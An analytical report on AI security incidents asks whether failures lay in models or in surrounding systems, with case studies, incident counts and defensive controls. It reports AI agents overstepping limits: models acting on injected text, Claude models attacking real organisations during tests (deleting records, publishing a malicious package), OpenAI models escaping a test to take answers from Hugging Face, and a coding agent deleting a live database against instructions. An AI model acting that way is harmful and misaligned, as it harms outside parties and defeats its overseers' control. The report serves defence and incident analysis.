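The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan made the flaw public on 9 February. The company then removed the sorting job within 30 minutes and started to replace its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one.

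On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours. It compared its other releases since December with their source code and found no further tampering.

Cline has confirmed the unauthorised release, but the theft of the token is less well documented than the release. The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have obtained the token and credits Khan with finding signs of intrusion in the nightly job, but it does not quote any text that misled Claude. Khan tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's project, according to a statement listed in the AI Incident Database, so the thief was presumably someone else.

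If the token was stolen this way, both the model and Cline contributed to the failure. A perfect model would have read the report as a description of a problem and refused to run commands for its author. Cline could also have prevented the release by not letting Claude run commands, separating the two jobs' caches, answering Khan, or deleting the right token. Willison (2026) singles out the shared cache and the slow response to Khan's report. The attacker who struck TanStack in May also reached a release system through a cache, and that route involved no language model.

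In the Cline incident, Claude stopped reading the reports on 9 February, before the harm began, so its behaviour could not have affected the following eight days. The release was still possible only because Cline had left the token active. An investigator who starts from the day of the clean-up will therefore find an ordinary mistake with a credential, and will find that the model contributed only by applying the counterfactual test to the whole incident.

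Anthropic could make Claude harder to mislead, but it had no control over what Cline allowed Claude to do. Cline has since removed the sorting job and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on a management page.

### What did the AI tool do at Binance?

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report, which traces the attack to June, when an engineer downloaded a developer tool that contained malware. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several rounds of interviews with an invented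 company, the engineer downloaded a coding test that also contained malware.

On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of systems belonging to two developers who worked on the exchange's wallets, the software that holds its currency. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers. The attackers were still withdrawing money almost four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

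Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's own AI tool was the only new element. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other elements, including the fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and says, "None of it required a model." Segal also calls this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a company's own AI tools. The word "large" matters because attackers had already tried to turn Amazon Q against its users, and the flaw at Cline lay in the company's own assistant.

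Segal's description of the attack is convincing, but it doesn't settle whether the model failed, because none of these accounts includes what the attackers asked the tool to do. They were working from an engineer's computer, so their request may have looked like the engineer's own. If it was a routine request that the engineer was entitled to make, a perfect model would have carried it out too, since it had no way to detect that an attacker was typing. The failure would then lie outside the model. If the attackers asked for something that no engineer in that job should need, such as control of a colleague's computer, a perfect model might have refused, and the case would be mixed.

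Binance could resolve this by publishing the tool's record of the session and its permissions. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company has rebuilt the affected systems and retired the engineers' credentials. Both steps were necessary whatever the tool did, because the attackers needed stolen credentials for the theft itself.

### The invented company that turned out to be real

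In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems during security tests, with no outside attacker involved. These cases concern the safety of people outside the test as well as security. The test environment has the role that the components around the model have in other incidents.

Irregular, a company that tests models for leading AI developers, built an exercise to measure whether a model could help a dishonest employee get into a company's database. The model received the name of a fictional company and the internal addresses of the imitation systems it was supposed to attack. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the name matched a real but little-known web domain, which Irregular's usual check had missed. The exercise was also connected to the internet by mistake. In a few runs, models attacked the real domain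 instead of the imitation systems and reached a live database.

These attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to notice because the records of such tests are full of attacks the models are meant to carry out. Irregular has since switched off the exercise and plans to check invented names before every run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time.

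Irregular does not believe the incident shows anything notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model. It argues that the real site lacked common protections, so most leading models could easily have broken into it. That is a good argument about the models' skill, but it doesn't address whether they should have attacked the site at all.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. One outside partner had built all the exercises. Anthropic doesn't name the partner, but Irregular gives the same date, 30 July, for its customers' first disclosure. Ofonagoro's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) reported that incidents at three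 developers involved the same testing company.

In the exercises, Claude was told that it had no internet access, which was false. The exercises also set no limits on where it could search. This is compatible with Irregular's statement that the models had the right internal addresses, because listing places to look does not rule out looking elsewhere.

At first Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to operational failures", since the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgement. After a closer investigation it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning, and that they had been reckless, meaning willing to cause harm in order to finish a task. The three models it studied in depth behaved differently:

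- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, because the name matched and the site was reachable. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. When it eventually noticed its mistake, it stopped.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

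Anthropic tested its new explanation by rerunning the models from points within the original sessions with different evidence. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, which suggests that it had not attacked just because it believed it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped by luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

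These experiments are better evidence than the models' written reasoning, which was the main basis for the July judgement, but they still come from Anthropic, which trained the models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. The finding also reflects badly on Anthropic's own product, which makes it more credible than one that blamed the partner.

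The day after the July report, McKerchar, a security executive at Sophos, reached a different conclusion in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. McKerchar treats the incidents mainly as failures of containment, where the outcome still depends on long-established security practices. Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. The later September experiments don't refute this view, because a reckless model on an isolated network can't harm outsiders.

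Irregular could have prevented the harm by sealing the network, or reduced the risk by choosing a safer name and setting clear limits. Anthropic could have checked the isolation itself or watched the runs as they happened. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks because they would have interfered with the test. It later found that the safeguards in a newer product, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three of the main incidents. The company with the matching name had weak security but had never agreed to take part in a test.

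That same July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a case in which model conduct was central. Models that were "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal entered Hugging Face's systems without permission.

### How the expected standard of behaviour changes the answer

Whether a model failed depends on what it should have done. EchoLeak and Cline are pure engineering failures if engineers should expect some injections to succeed. But if a model should ignore instructions in documents, as the counterfactual test assumes, then the model failed as well as the engineering in both cases.

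That standard does not settle the evaluation incidents. In Irregular's exercise, the model was instructed to attack a company with a certain name and assured that everything was simulated. If a good model may trust such a briefing, Opus 4.7 did roughly what it was told, and the failure lies with the people who wrote the instructions. But the attack is a mixed case, with the model partly at fault, if a good model should also notice signs that the briefing is wrong and stop before it harms outsiders.

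Anthropic changed its mind along these lines between July and September, partly because of new evidence from the experiments. It had also begun to ask whether the models had good grounds for believing in the simulation, rather than only whether they believed in it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes a July passage in which the company had already said that a model should recognise that a target is real and stop without being prompted.

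The stricter standard is reasonable for a model that can carry out attacks. A human security tester who had been promised a sealed network, and then found a working public website with real customers' data, would be expected to stop and ask. The standard is harder to apply to the Binance tool, because an assistant that questioned every unusual request might have slowed the thieves but would also have annoyed honest engineers with unusual jobs to do.

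The cases don't support dividing the blame in a mixed case into percentages, such as 70% for the surroundings and 30% for the model. In EchoLeak, either better behaviour by the model or a closed outgoing route would have prevented the whole theft, so each could be assigned 100% of the blame. A more useful measure of each side's share is how much a realistic improvement on that side would have reduced the chance of harm.

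Anthropic's tests allow a rough estimate of this kind. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Better training may have removed more than half of the risk in that situation, whereas a sealed network would have removed nearly all the risk to outsiders. The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so they might behave better in a real case. Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 is much lower because it counts every advanced simulation, including those in which the model never left the imitation systems.

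Testers cannot always seal the network. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately connected it. Because the connection was not a mistake, the incident depended much more on how the model behaved.

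## Do the counts show that most AI security incidents lie outside the model?

In his CyberScoop commentary, David Schwed claims that real incidents "frequently involve the glue", by which he means telemetry, orchestration, plug-ins and vendor services. The claim is modest, since "frequently" could mean a third of incidents, and Schwed does not count any. His only statistic, from Palo Alto Networks, is that 99% of organisations faced at least one attack on an AI system in a year, which does not show where the attackers got in. Schwed is chief operating officer of SVRN, which builds decentralised AI infrastructure, and his commentary criticises vendors who present AI security mainly as cloud protection.

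Mario Vuksan makes the stronger claim in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all of the year's AI agent incidents "ran through the software supply chain". Vuksan's company, ReversingLabs, sells the inspection of software packages and model files that the commentary recommends.

The commentary supports this with examples:

- Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages, then attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.
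- Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests.
- Researchers attributed more than 2,000 uploads to RubyGems, a registry for the Ruby language, to OpenAI agents. OpenAI says the agents' tasks were benign, but RubyGems removed more than 500 of the packages as malicious.
- A coding agent built on Claude Opus added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency project. The attackers, whom ReversingLabs links to North Korea, had written the package's documentation to persuade AI assistants.

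Packages appear in most of these cases, though Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's data through its website. More importantly, an attack's route doesn't show whether the model failed. A perfect model would not have attacked Hugging Face, whatever flaw the package server had. Vuksan even writes that the escapes from tests "show agents misusing the access they were given". Nearly all agent incidents could therefore run through the supply chain even if models were at fault in most of them.

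### What the Agent Incident Registry counts

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They merged 602 candidates into 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They required each record to have a retrievable source and a quotation from it that establishes the event. They left out deepfakes, disputes over training data, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) that produced only text.

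The curators label each record with one or more of 12 attack surfaces, such as coding agents, browser agents, tool servers, agent frameworks, and skills or plug-ins. Their paper gives totals by the AI's role and by how each event became public, but not by surface. Even totals by surface would not show whether most incidents lie outside the model, because a "coding agent" record could describe a model that obeyed a malicious instruction or a thief who stole the agent's token.

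An agent acted in 380 of the 487 records (78%). This seems to contradict Schwed, but 285 of the records are disclosed vulnerabilities or researchers' demonstrations, and only five of those harmed a real party. A generative AI agent acted in 44 (48%) of the 92 records of real attacks that did real harm. In the others, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or the system was not generative AI.

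Even that 48% doesn't measure how often models fail. An agent that installs a tampered package has acted, but a perfect model might have installed it too. The curators marked the AI's role as debatable in 113 records. The sample also favours incidents involving the model because each one must have an agent-specific mechanism, so the theft at Mixpanel probably would not qualify.

Nearly half of the registry's records with a real victim (87 of 184) are safety failures that nobody provoked. About half of those involve physical machines that do not use generative AI. The rest include a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the programming platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Unprovoked failures are not security incidents in the strict sense, so they don't count against Schwed, but a company that plans only for attackers would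 overlook them.

The counts also depend heavily on who publishes. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. The registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), carries the warning "Counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked." Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, also warn against using the catalogue to estimate how often agents fail.

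### Advisories, complaints and surveys

Advisories give a more uniform record, though of flaws rather than incidents. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned language models or related tools. The most common weaknesses were code injection, command injection and the unsafe loading of untrusted data, all of which are much older than language models. The study found no new class of coding mistake.

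They then labelled a random sample of 100 of the advisories about AI software, using a list of AI risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. The most common label was "supply chain", which applied to 44 advisories. This label covers weaknesses in any component of an AI product, so those advisories need not involve packages that someone had tampered with.

Three of the other labels describe ways a model's behaviour can contribute: prompt injection (18 advisories), excessive agency, which means giving a model too much power (20), and careless handling of a model's output (12). Of the 100 advisories, 29 had at least one of these labels. In one of them, an attacker's prompt influenced what the model sent to a tool, which passed it on to a function that runs commands. A programmer would call this command injection, which doesn't indicate that a model was involved. Conventional weaknesses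 therefore do dominate in the code, but this finding understates how often a model's behaviour helps an attacker reach them.

Developers' own complaints show the same pattern. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related posts on Hugging Face and GitHub, then read a sample of 753. They counted 945 mentions of problems in a project's own software and infrastructure, 339 in outside tools, 164 in the model and 77 in its data. By this count, 84% of the problems lay outside the model and its data.

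The largest group, with 325 mentions, is incompatibilities, such as a crash caused by the wrong type of file. Many people would not call these security problems, and leaving them out lowers the share to 80%. The researchers selected the projects in January 2025, so their sample mostly predates the spread of tool servers and skills. They also found few solutions for problems with models and data, which may discourage developers from reporting these problems.

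IBM (2026) comes closer to counting actual breaches. Its survey covered 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, and more than 20% of them reported one that targeted AI models or applications. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations and compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins. IBM's announcement does not give the overlap between them, so together they could explain anywhere from 27% to 54% of these breaches. For the 2025 edition, ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* puts supply-chain compromise, which included apps, APIs and plug-ins, at 30%.

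The counts also don't measure cost, so failures of the model could do more damage in total even if they were less common. IBM found that the most expensive types of AI incident were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. Only about 120 organisations reported an AI breach of any kind, so each average may reflect just a few cases.

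Some widely quoted figures do not count incidents. Black Kite, which rates companies' security, scanned 18,160 AI suppliers and reported in November 2026 that 34.2% had at least one critical unpatched flaw (Black Kite, 2026). *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) explains that Black Kite compared the software versions visible from outside with lists of known flaws. A supplier may have repaired a flaw without changing the version number, and Black Kite's research chief, Ferhat Dikbiyik, calls each match "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

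Black Kite tested more closely for one of these flaws, which can knock a web service offline. Before the test, 2,902 companies had appeared exposed based on version numbers. The test found that 963 were exposed and 1,059 were not, and it was inconclusive for the other 880. Fewer than half of the companies it could check were therefore exposed, though the share may differ for other flaws. Black Kite sells these ratings, and several insurers use them to decide whom to cover.

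Orca Security, another vendor, got a very different number by counting flaws of any severity, whereas Black Kite counted critical ones. Orca found at least one known vulnerability at 81.2% of companies that run AI packages, according to Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026). *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, reports 2,130 AI-related CVEs in 2025, but few known flaws matter much to attackers. Black Kite judged that only 58 of the more than 48,000 CVEs of all kinds published that year were a genuine threat to companies' supply chains.

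### Twelve incidents, coded one by one

The counterfactual test is applied below to twelve incidents for which companies or researchers have described at least part of how the harm came about. The selection favours failures in components around the model, so the results are not an estimate for AI incidents in general, but they do show how much such an estimate depends on how incidents are coded. "Mixed" means that a fix to either the model or the surrounding components would have prevented the harm.

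| Incident | Entry point | Credential stolen or used | Result of the test | Type of event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel | Text messages to staff | Employee login (probable) | Outside | Attack |
| Braintrust | Cloud account | Customers' API keys (probable) | Outside | Attack |
| Fireworks AI | Internal systems | Internal credentials, then customers' keys | Outside | Attack |
| Drift | Code-hosting account | OAuth tokens | Outside | Attack |
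| Vercel | AI office assistant's cloud environment | OAuth token | Outside | Attack |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Tampered security scanner | Publishing token | Outside | Attack |
| JetBrains plug-ins | Malicious plug-ins | API keys that users entered | Outside | Attack |
| McKinsey's Lilli | Function that required no login | None | Outside | Demonstration |
| EchoLeak | Email that Copilot read | None | Mixed | Demonstration |
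| Cline | Problem report that Claude read (probable) | Publishing token | Mixed | Attack |
| Anthropic's security tests | Accidental internet connection | Credentials from an outside system | Mixed | Harm without an attacker |
| Binance | Malware in a fake coding test | Employees' credentials | Undetermined | Attack |

Eight of the twelve failures lay outside the model, but other reasonable ways of counting give different shares:

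| Way of counting | Outside the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As coded | 8 of 12 | 67% |
| Demonstrations left out | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Demonstrations and Anthropic's tests left out | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Fireworks counted as three losses (Uber, Notion and Cursor) | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Mixed cases moved to "outside" | 11 of 12 | 92% |

Reclassifying the mixed cases changes the share most. Someone with a more lenient standard for model behaviour would count all three as outside the model. If Binance then published records showing that its AI tool had received only routine requests, the share would reach 100%, even though the attacks themselves would be the same.

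The unit of counting can matter even more. Drift would account for most of the total if incidents were counted by victims, because Google considered more than 700 organisations potentially affected. If they were counted by money, the largest share would come from the $6.3 billion theft from Binance, the only case in which nobody outside the company can tell whether the model failed.

It can also be unclear what the incident was. No model could have prevented the tampering with the Amazon Q extension, but the planned deletion of files depended on the assistant following instructions. Huang's *Coding Agent Security* reports that researchers dispute Amazon's statement that the added code never ran, though they believe it caused no damage. A coder would write "outside" if they treated the tampering as the incident, but "mixed" if they treated the attempted deletion as the incident.

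The credentials column depends less on such judgements, because its count stays the same whatever standard of behaviour one expects from a model. In ten of the twelve cases, an attacker or a model stole or used a credential, although for Mixpanel and Braintrust this is an inference.

### What never enters the counts

Many countries' laws require companies to report the theft of personal data. The national total of affected Uber drivers, for example, came from a filing with the Texas authorities. These laws do not require a company to report that someone manipulated its model into giving false answers, unless personal data also leaks. Kumar and colleagues note that a public database of data breaches carries a warning about this kind of skew from reporting laws. Incidents like those at Mixpanel or Uber are therefore much more likely to become public than one in which an outsider talks a customer-service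 assistant into granting refunds.

Even incidents that are discovered can go unnoticed for months. According to Vuksan's commentary, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health-statistics portal in June 2026. The agency that runs the portal learned of it on 10 September. A count made in August would therefore have missed a case in which a model's conduct was central.

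Vulnerability advisories leave out most model failures by design. OpenAI (2025) does not assign CVEs for jailbreaks or other model behaviour. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends this approach by arguing that a model misled by a hostile prompt is working as trained, so the flaw belongs to the application that failed to control access or detect the attack. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for models deliberately poisoned during training. This rule is a sensible way to decide who should issue a repair, but it would place almost every recorded flaw outside the model even if attackers misled models every day.

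The same policies also leave some failures outside the model uncounted. OpenAI does not assign CVEs for misconfigurations and generally does not assign them for flaws on its own servers. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36% of AI vendors gave outsiders no way to report a flaw of any kind. Conventional security flaws were in scope in 90% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. However, vendors more often paid higher rewards for AI-related flaws, which gives researchers a reason to look for them.

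Breach laws and CVE rules inflate the share of failures outside the model, while the registry's entry rules and researchers' interest in prompt injection inflate the model's share. Nobody knows how large these biases are. The evidence is enough to support Schwed's "frequently". "Most" is probably right for confirmed thefts of data and credentials, where many cases pass the counterfactual test, but none of these counts can establish it for AI security incidents as a whole.

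Even a complete list of incidents would not show which component is the most dangerous. A typical deployment has one model and perhaps a dozen surrounding components, so one would expect more failures outside the model even if the model were the weakest single part. Comparing the components' risks requires a denominator, such as the number of systems in use or the number of sessions.

The number of AI systems open to attack, the denominator for any incident rate, is also changing fast. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys counted 267,915 servers with exposed AI software in July 2026, 63% more than nine months earlier. If attacks on these servers had risen by 50% over that period, the average risk to each one would still have fallen. Scans also miss systems that cannot be reached from the internet, including many company assistants.

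Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations is a rare example of a rate with a known denominator, but it covers tests, not products in daily use. Companies that run AI assistants could calculate a similar rate from their own records, such as the number of sessions per million that led to an action the user had not authorised. To compare the model with the systems around it, they would also have to record where each failure occurred.

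## Where should defence effort go?

A company can choose its defences without knowing how often each component fails, because published attack chains show which step each control would have interrupted. The controls below are in the order of a typical attack, from the data a vendor receives to the day the customer cuts the vendor off. A few are recorded as having protected a company during a real attack. For the rest, we infer from the victims' own accounts that they would have worked.

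### Send vendors less, and take the secrets out

Sending a vendor less data limits what a thief can steal from it. OpenAI could have sent Mixpanel random ID numbers and kept the list matching them to names and email addresses to itself. It is safe to infer that the thief would then have learned which browsers some people used, but not who they were. Sophos comes close to a recorded example of this approach working, since it used Drift without linking it to Salesforce and so had less data at risk.

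The control is somewhat inconvenient because staff who want to contact a user about a problem on the site must look the person up in-house. It also helps less when the vendor needs the sensitive data to do its job. Uber's provider, for example, could not have processed driver's licences without receiving the images.

Traces need separate treatment because passwords end up in them by accident. Before a system stores a trace, a scanner can search it for strings that look like keys, many of which begin with a recognisable prefix, and blank them out. At Cursor this would probably have broken the link between old coding sessions and the company's internal tools, though that too is inference. Scanning would have made no difference at Mixpanel, whose dataset contained no secrets.

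Scanners miss passwords that look like ordinary words, and they sometimes blank out a harmless string that a programmer needs to find a fault. They can also fail unnoticed. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes such a failure in LangSmith, a service that records AI sessions. Developers could set its software to hide a model's outputs, but when a model delivered its answer piece by piece, as most chatbots do, the software recorded every piece in full. Later versions fixed this. A developer can check for such gaps by typing a fake key into a session and searching the stored record for it.

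### Make a stolen credential hard to use

A vendor's credential should give access only to what the job needs, expire soon, and work only from the vendor's own network. The network restriction has the best evidence of any control in these cases, because Okta's logs recorded the Drift intruder trying and failing to use a stolen token. Okta had required this restriction and several other protections from its critical software suppliers since late 2023. Okta also credits these protections with keeping it safe when thieves took tokens from Gainsight, but that evidence is weaker because Okta reports no failed attempts.

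Okta had to move its whole staff onto a private network with fixed exit addresses so that the restriction could cover employees as well as software. Short credential lifetimes have a drawback too, because an overnight job stops if the system that renews its credential fails. No restriction on credentials would have protected McKinsey's assistant Lilli, because the vulnerable function didn't require one.

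The rules for MCP tool servers apply the same idea. A server that uses MCP's authorization scheme must accept only tokens issued for that server and must not pass a caller's token on to another service. Kraishan found code that appeared to pass tokens on in 98 of 14,353 servers, and about four in five of the findings checked by hand were correct. The fault is therefore rare, but it is more dangerous on a remote server, because the user's credential is then on a machine the user doesn't control. MCP's security guidance also advises giving an agent minimal permissions at first and asking for more when a task requires them. By contrast, a Vercel employee granted Context.ai's office assistant "Allow All" permissions.

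Vercel could also have required an administrator to approve the connection. Google Workspace and similar services let a company block outside applications until someone reviews them. This review would probably have stopped the intrusion at Vercel, unless a busy reviewer had approved the connection as readily as the employee did. It would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because Drift's customers had approved the application.

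Reviewing every application is a lot of work. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026), an article promoting a report linked to the security vendor Reco, counts roughly 1,280 outside products with AI features in the environments studied. Only about 282 of them used single sign-on, a central login that lets a company see and control who uses which product. The systems that manage employees' logins don't detect the other thousand or so by default, though those products are not necessarily dangerous.

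Approval also misses agents that arrive inside products a company already uses. In August 2026 Salesforce launched Slack Code, which lets a user call a coding agent into a chat. The agent can read the conversation and propose changes to the company's code, but the company may have approved Slack years earlier, when it was only a chat program. Administrators therefore need to review existing permissions from time to time. Vercel made one such check easy by publishing the ID of the Context.ai application that potentially exposed hundreds of users at many organisations.

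### What a narrower key is worth

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose the food wholesaler pays a vendor to read its customers' invoices with an AI model. The expected yearly loss is the chance that someone breaks into the vendor and uses the wholesaler's key, times the number of records the key can reach, times the loss per record.

A broad, permanent key lets the vendor open a full year of invoices at any time, while a narrow, expiring key opens only the current week's invoices and lasts an hour. The example assumes that half of the thieves who copy an hourly key try to use it after it has expired.

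| | Broad, permanent key | Narrow, expiring key |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a break-in with a usable key | 5% | 2.5% |
| Invoices within reach | 200,000 | 4,000 |
| Loss per invoice | $50 | $50 |
| Expected yearly loss | $500,000 | $5,000 |

The narrow key reduces the expected loss by a factor of 100. A factor of 50 comes from the smaller number of invoices and a factor of two from the expiry, so if the wholesaler has time for one change, it should limit what the key can open. The comparison doesn't depend on the 5%, which nobody can estimate well. If the true chance were 1%, both expected losses would fall to a fifth, and the narrow key's would still be 100 times smaller.

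How much to spend depends on the chance. At 5%, the narrow key saves an expected $495,000 a year, which easily justifies $50,000 of engineering. If the vendor could reach only 2,000 invoices to begin with, the expected loss would be $5,000, and the same work would be a waste of money.

Some costs don't shrink with the number of records. If every break-in at the vendor costs the wholesaler $200,000 for lawyers and investigators, that adds $10,000 a year to both columns, and the narrow key is then only 34 times better. An average loss per record also hides the worst cases. At Cursor, the few old traces that contained working credentials did far more damage than the rest.

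When someone steals a key to a paid AI service, the loss depends on how long they use it rather than how many records they take. Some victims in Greig's report lost more than $100,000 a day. At $100,000 a day, a customer who learns of the theft after three days has lost $300,000. A spending limit of $2,000 a day would have kept the loss to $6,000.

### Updates, build systems and outgoing connections

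Pinning software versions protected some LiteLLM customers from the malicious releases of March 2026. These customers ran the official bundle, which fixed the version of every package. Waiting three days before installing new releases would have protected others, but not the users of Amazon Q's altered extension.

Delaying an update is risky when it fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. Someone attacked Sysdig's decoy Langflow servers about 20 hours after the developers announced a flaw, so a company that always waits three days to update would have been exposed for most of that wait. An exception for security fixes solves this, but someone has to read the announcements and decide which fixes are urgent.

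Tool servers need a different kind of pinning, because a remote server can change without the user installing anything. Kraishan suggests that the user's software record a server's host and package fingerprint on first use, and warn the user if either changes. Most warnings would be false alarms, since most servers that change hosts probably do so for ordinary reasons. The method also gives no protection against a server that was malicious from the start. A server's popularity is a poor substitute for checking its code, as Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code.

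In an isolated build system, jobs that run third-party tools can't access the credentials for publishing software. LiteLLM's managers named their single shared environment as one cause of the March attack, so there is good evidence that isolation would have stopped it. Isolation makes builds slower and requires more configuration, because isolated jobs can't share downloaded files as freely. It would not have stopped the tampering at Cursor, where the attacker altered the extension after its publisher had built it.

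Old access tokens can let an intruder into a well-separated system. After the Drift thefts, Salesloft stopped allowing personal access tokens and outside collaborators as ways into its code. Mandiant also confirmed that Drift's systems were separate from Salesloft's main product, and found only limited scouting by the intruder in the main product. The separation may have kept the intruder out, but the intruder may also have wanted only Drift's tokens.

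A server that can connect only to a short list of approved addresses can't easily deliver stolen data to an attacker. Such a list would probably have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending out credentials. Anthropic agrees that its models would not have broken into outside companies if the test had been isolated from the internet. But somebody has to maintain the list, and an agent that researches topics on the web can't work with a short one.

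Approved connections can also have flaws. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test through a package server that, as Vuksan notes, was there so that the models could install the tools they needed. A customer's list of approved connections would not have affected the Drift thefts either, because the data left Salesforce's computers without passing through the customer's network.

### Notice the theft and cut the vendor off

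A thief with a valid credential passes the login check but may still behave differently from the vendor. Alerts can flag an unusual network address, requesting program or amount of data. These signs were clear in the Drift incident. Salesloft told partners that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published set of addresses and that any other successful connection was suspect. Some of the intruder's requests also came from a program identified in the requests as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher".

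An alert on unknown addresses could therefore have caught the intruder's first successful request. Salesforce warned Zscaler about unauthorised addresses, but CyberScoop reports that the warning arrived a week after the thefts had ended. Zscaler's security chief said revoking the token "didn't really matter by that point". At Cloudflare the copying took just over three minutes, too fast for a person to respond, but an alert on the intruder's first login, five days earlier, would have left time to act.

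Detection has some recorded successes, though they limited the damage rather than preventing it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company relied largely on its own AI tools to discover an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. By then the agents had reached some internal datasets and several service credentials. Alerts of this kind also produce false alarms whenever a vendor changes its network or has a busy day. They would probably have missed the imitation Postmark server, which sent each email normally but added a hidden recipient.

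Once a company has noticed a theft, it has to cancel all of the vendor's access. The *Cybersecurity Framework* of NIST, the US standards agency, tells organisations to include suppliers in their incident planning and to plan for the end of each relationship. A company can run a simple rehearsal on a quiet day by revoking a vendor's credential, confirming that it no longer works, and recording what breaks. Cline would probably have learned from such a rehearsal that its management page did not list every token, before it deleted the wrong one in an emergency.

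The Drift case shows how much can break when a vendor's products are disconnected. As a precaution, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's main product, although nobody had found malicious activity in it. Salespeople could still make calls and book meetings, but Salesloft listed many functions that stopped working. Salespeople's activity no longer appeared in Salesforce, and their sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Customers had to reconcile the two sets of records before reconnecting. Drift was offline for 11 days, so its chatbot disappeared from customers' websites.

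Notion cut Fireworks off by the morning after the first warning, which shows that a large customer can act that fast. Notion had to switch off its Insights feature and stop running open models through Fireworks. 杨 reports that Fireworks also suspended some of its services, including the tools for uploading and downloading datasets. Customers that relied on those tools needed another way to get their data back. Rehearsal would not have recovered the data already stolen from Notion or from Mixpanel.

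### How long did customers wait?

A customer can't cancel a key or warn its own users until it hears of the break-in. The table counts from the latest date by which each vendor must have known about it.

| Vendor and customer | Vendor knew | Customer could act | Wait | Customer told the people affected | Further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel, OpenAI | 9 November 2025 | 25 November | 16 days | 26 November | 1 day |
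| Drift, Cloudflare | 20 August 2025 | 23 August | 3 days | 2 September | 10 days |
| Fireworks, Uber | 6 October 2026 | 9 October | 3 days | 10 November | 32 days |
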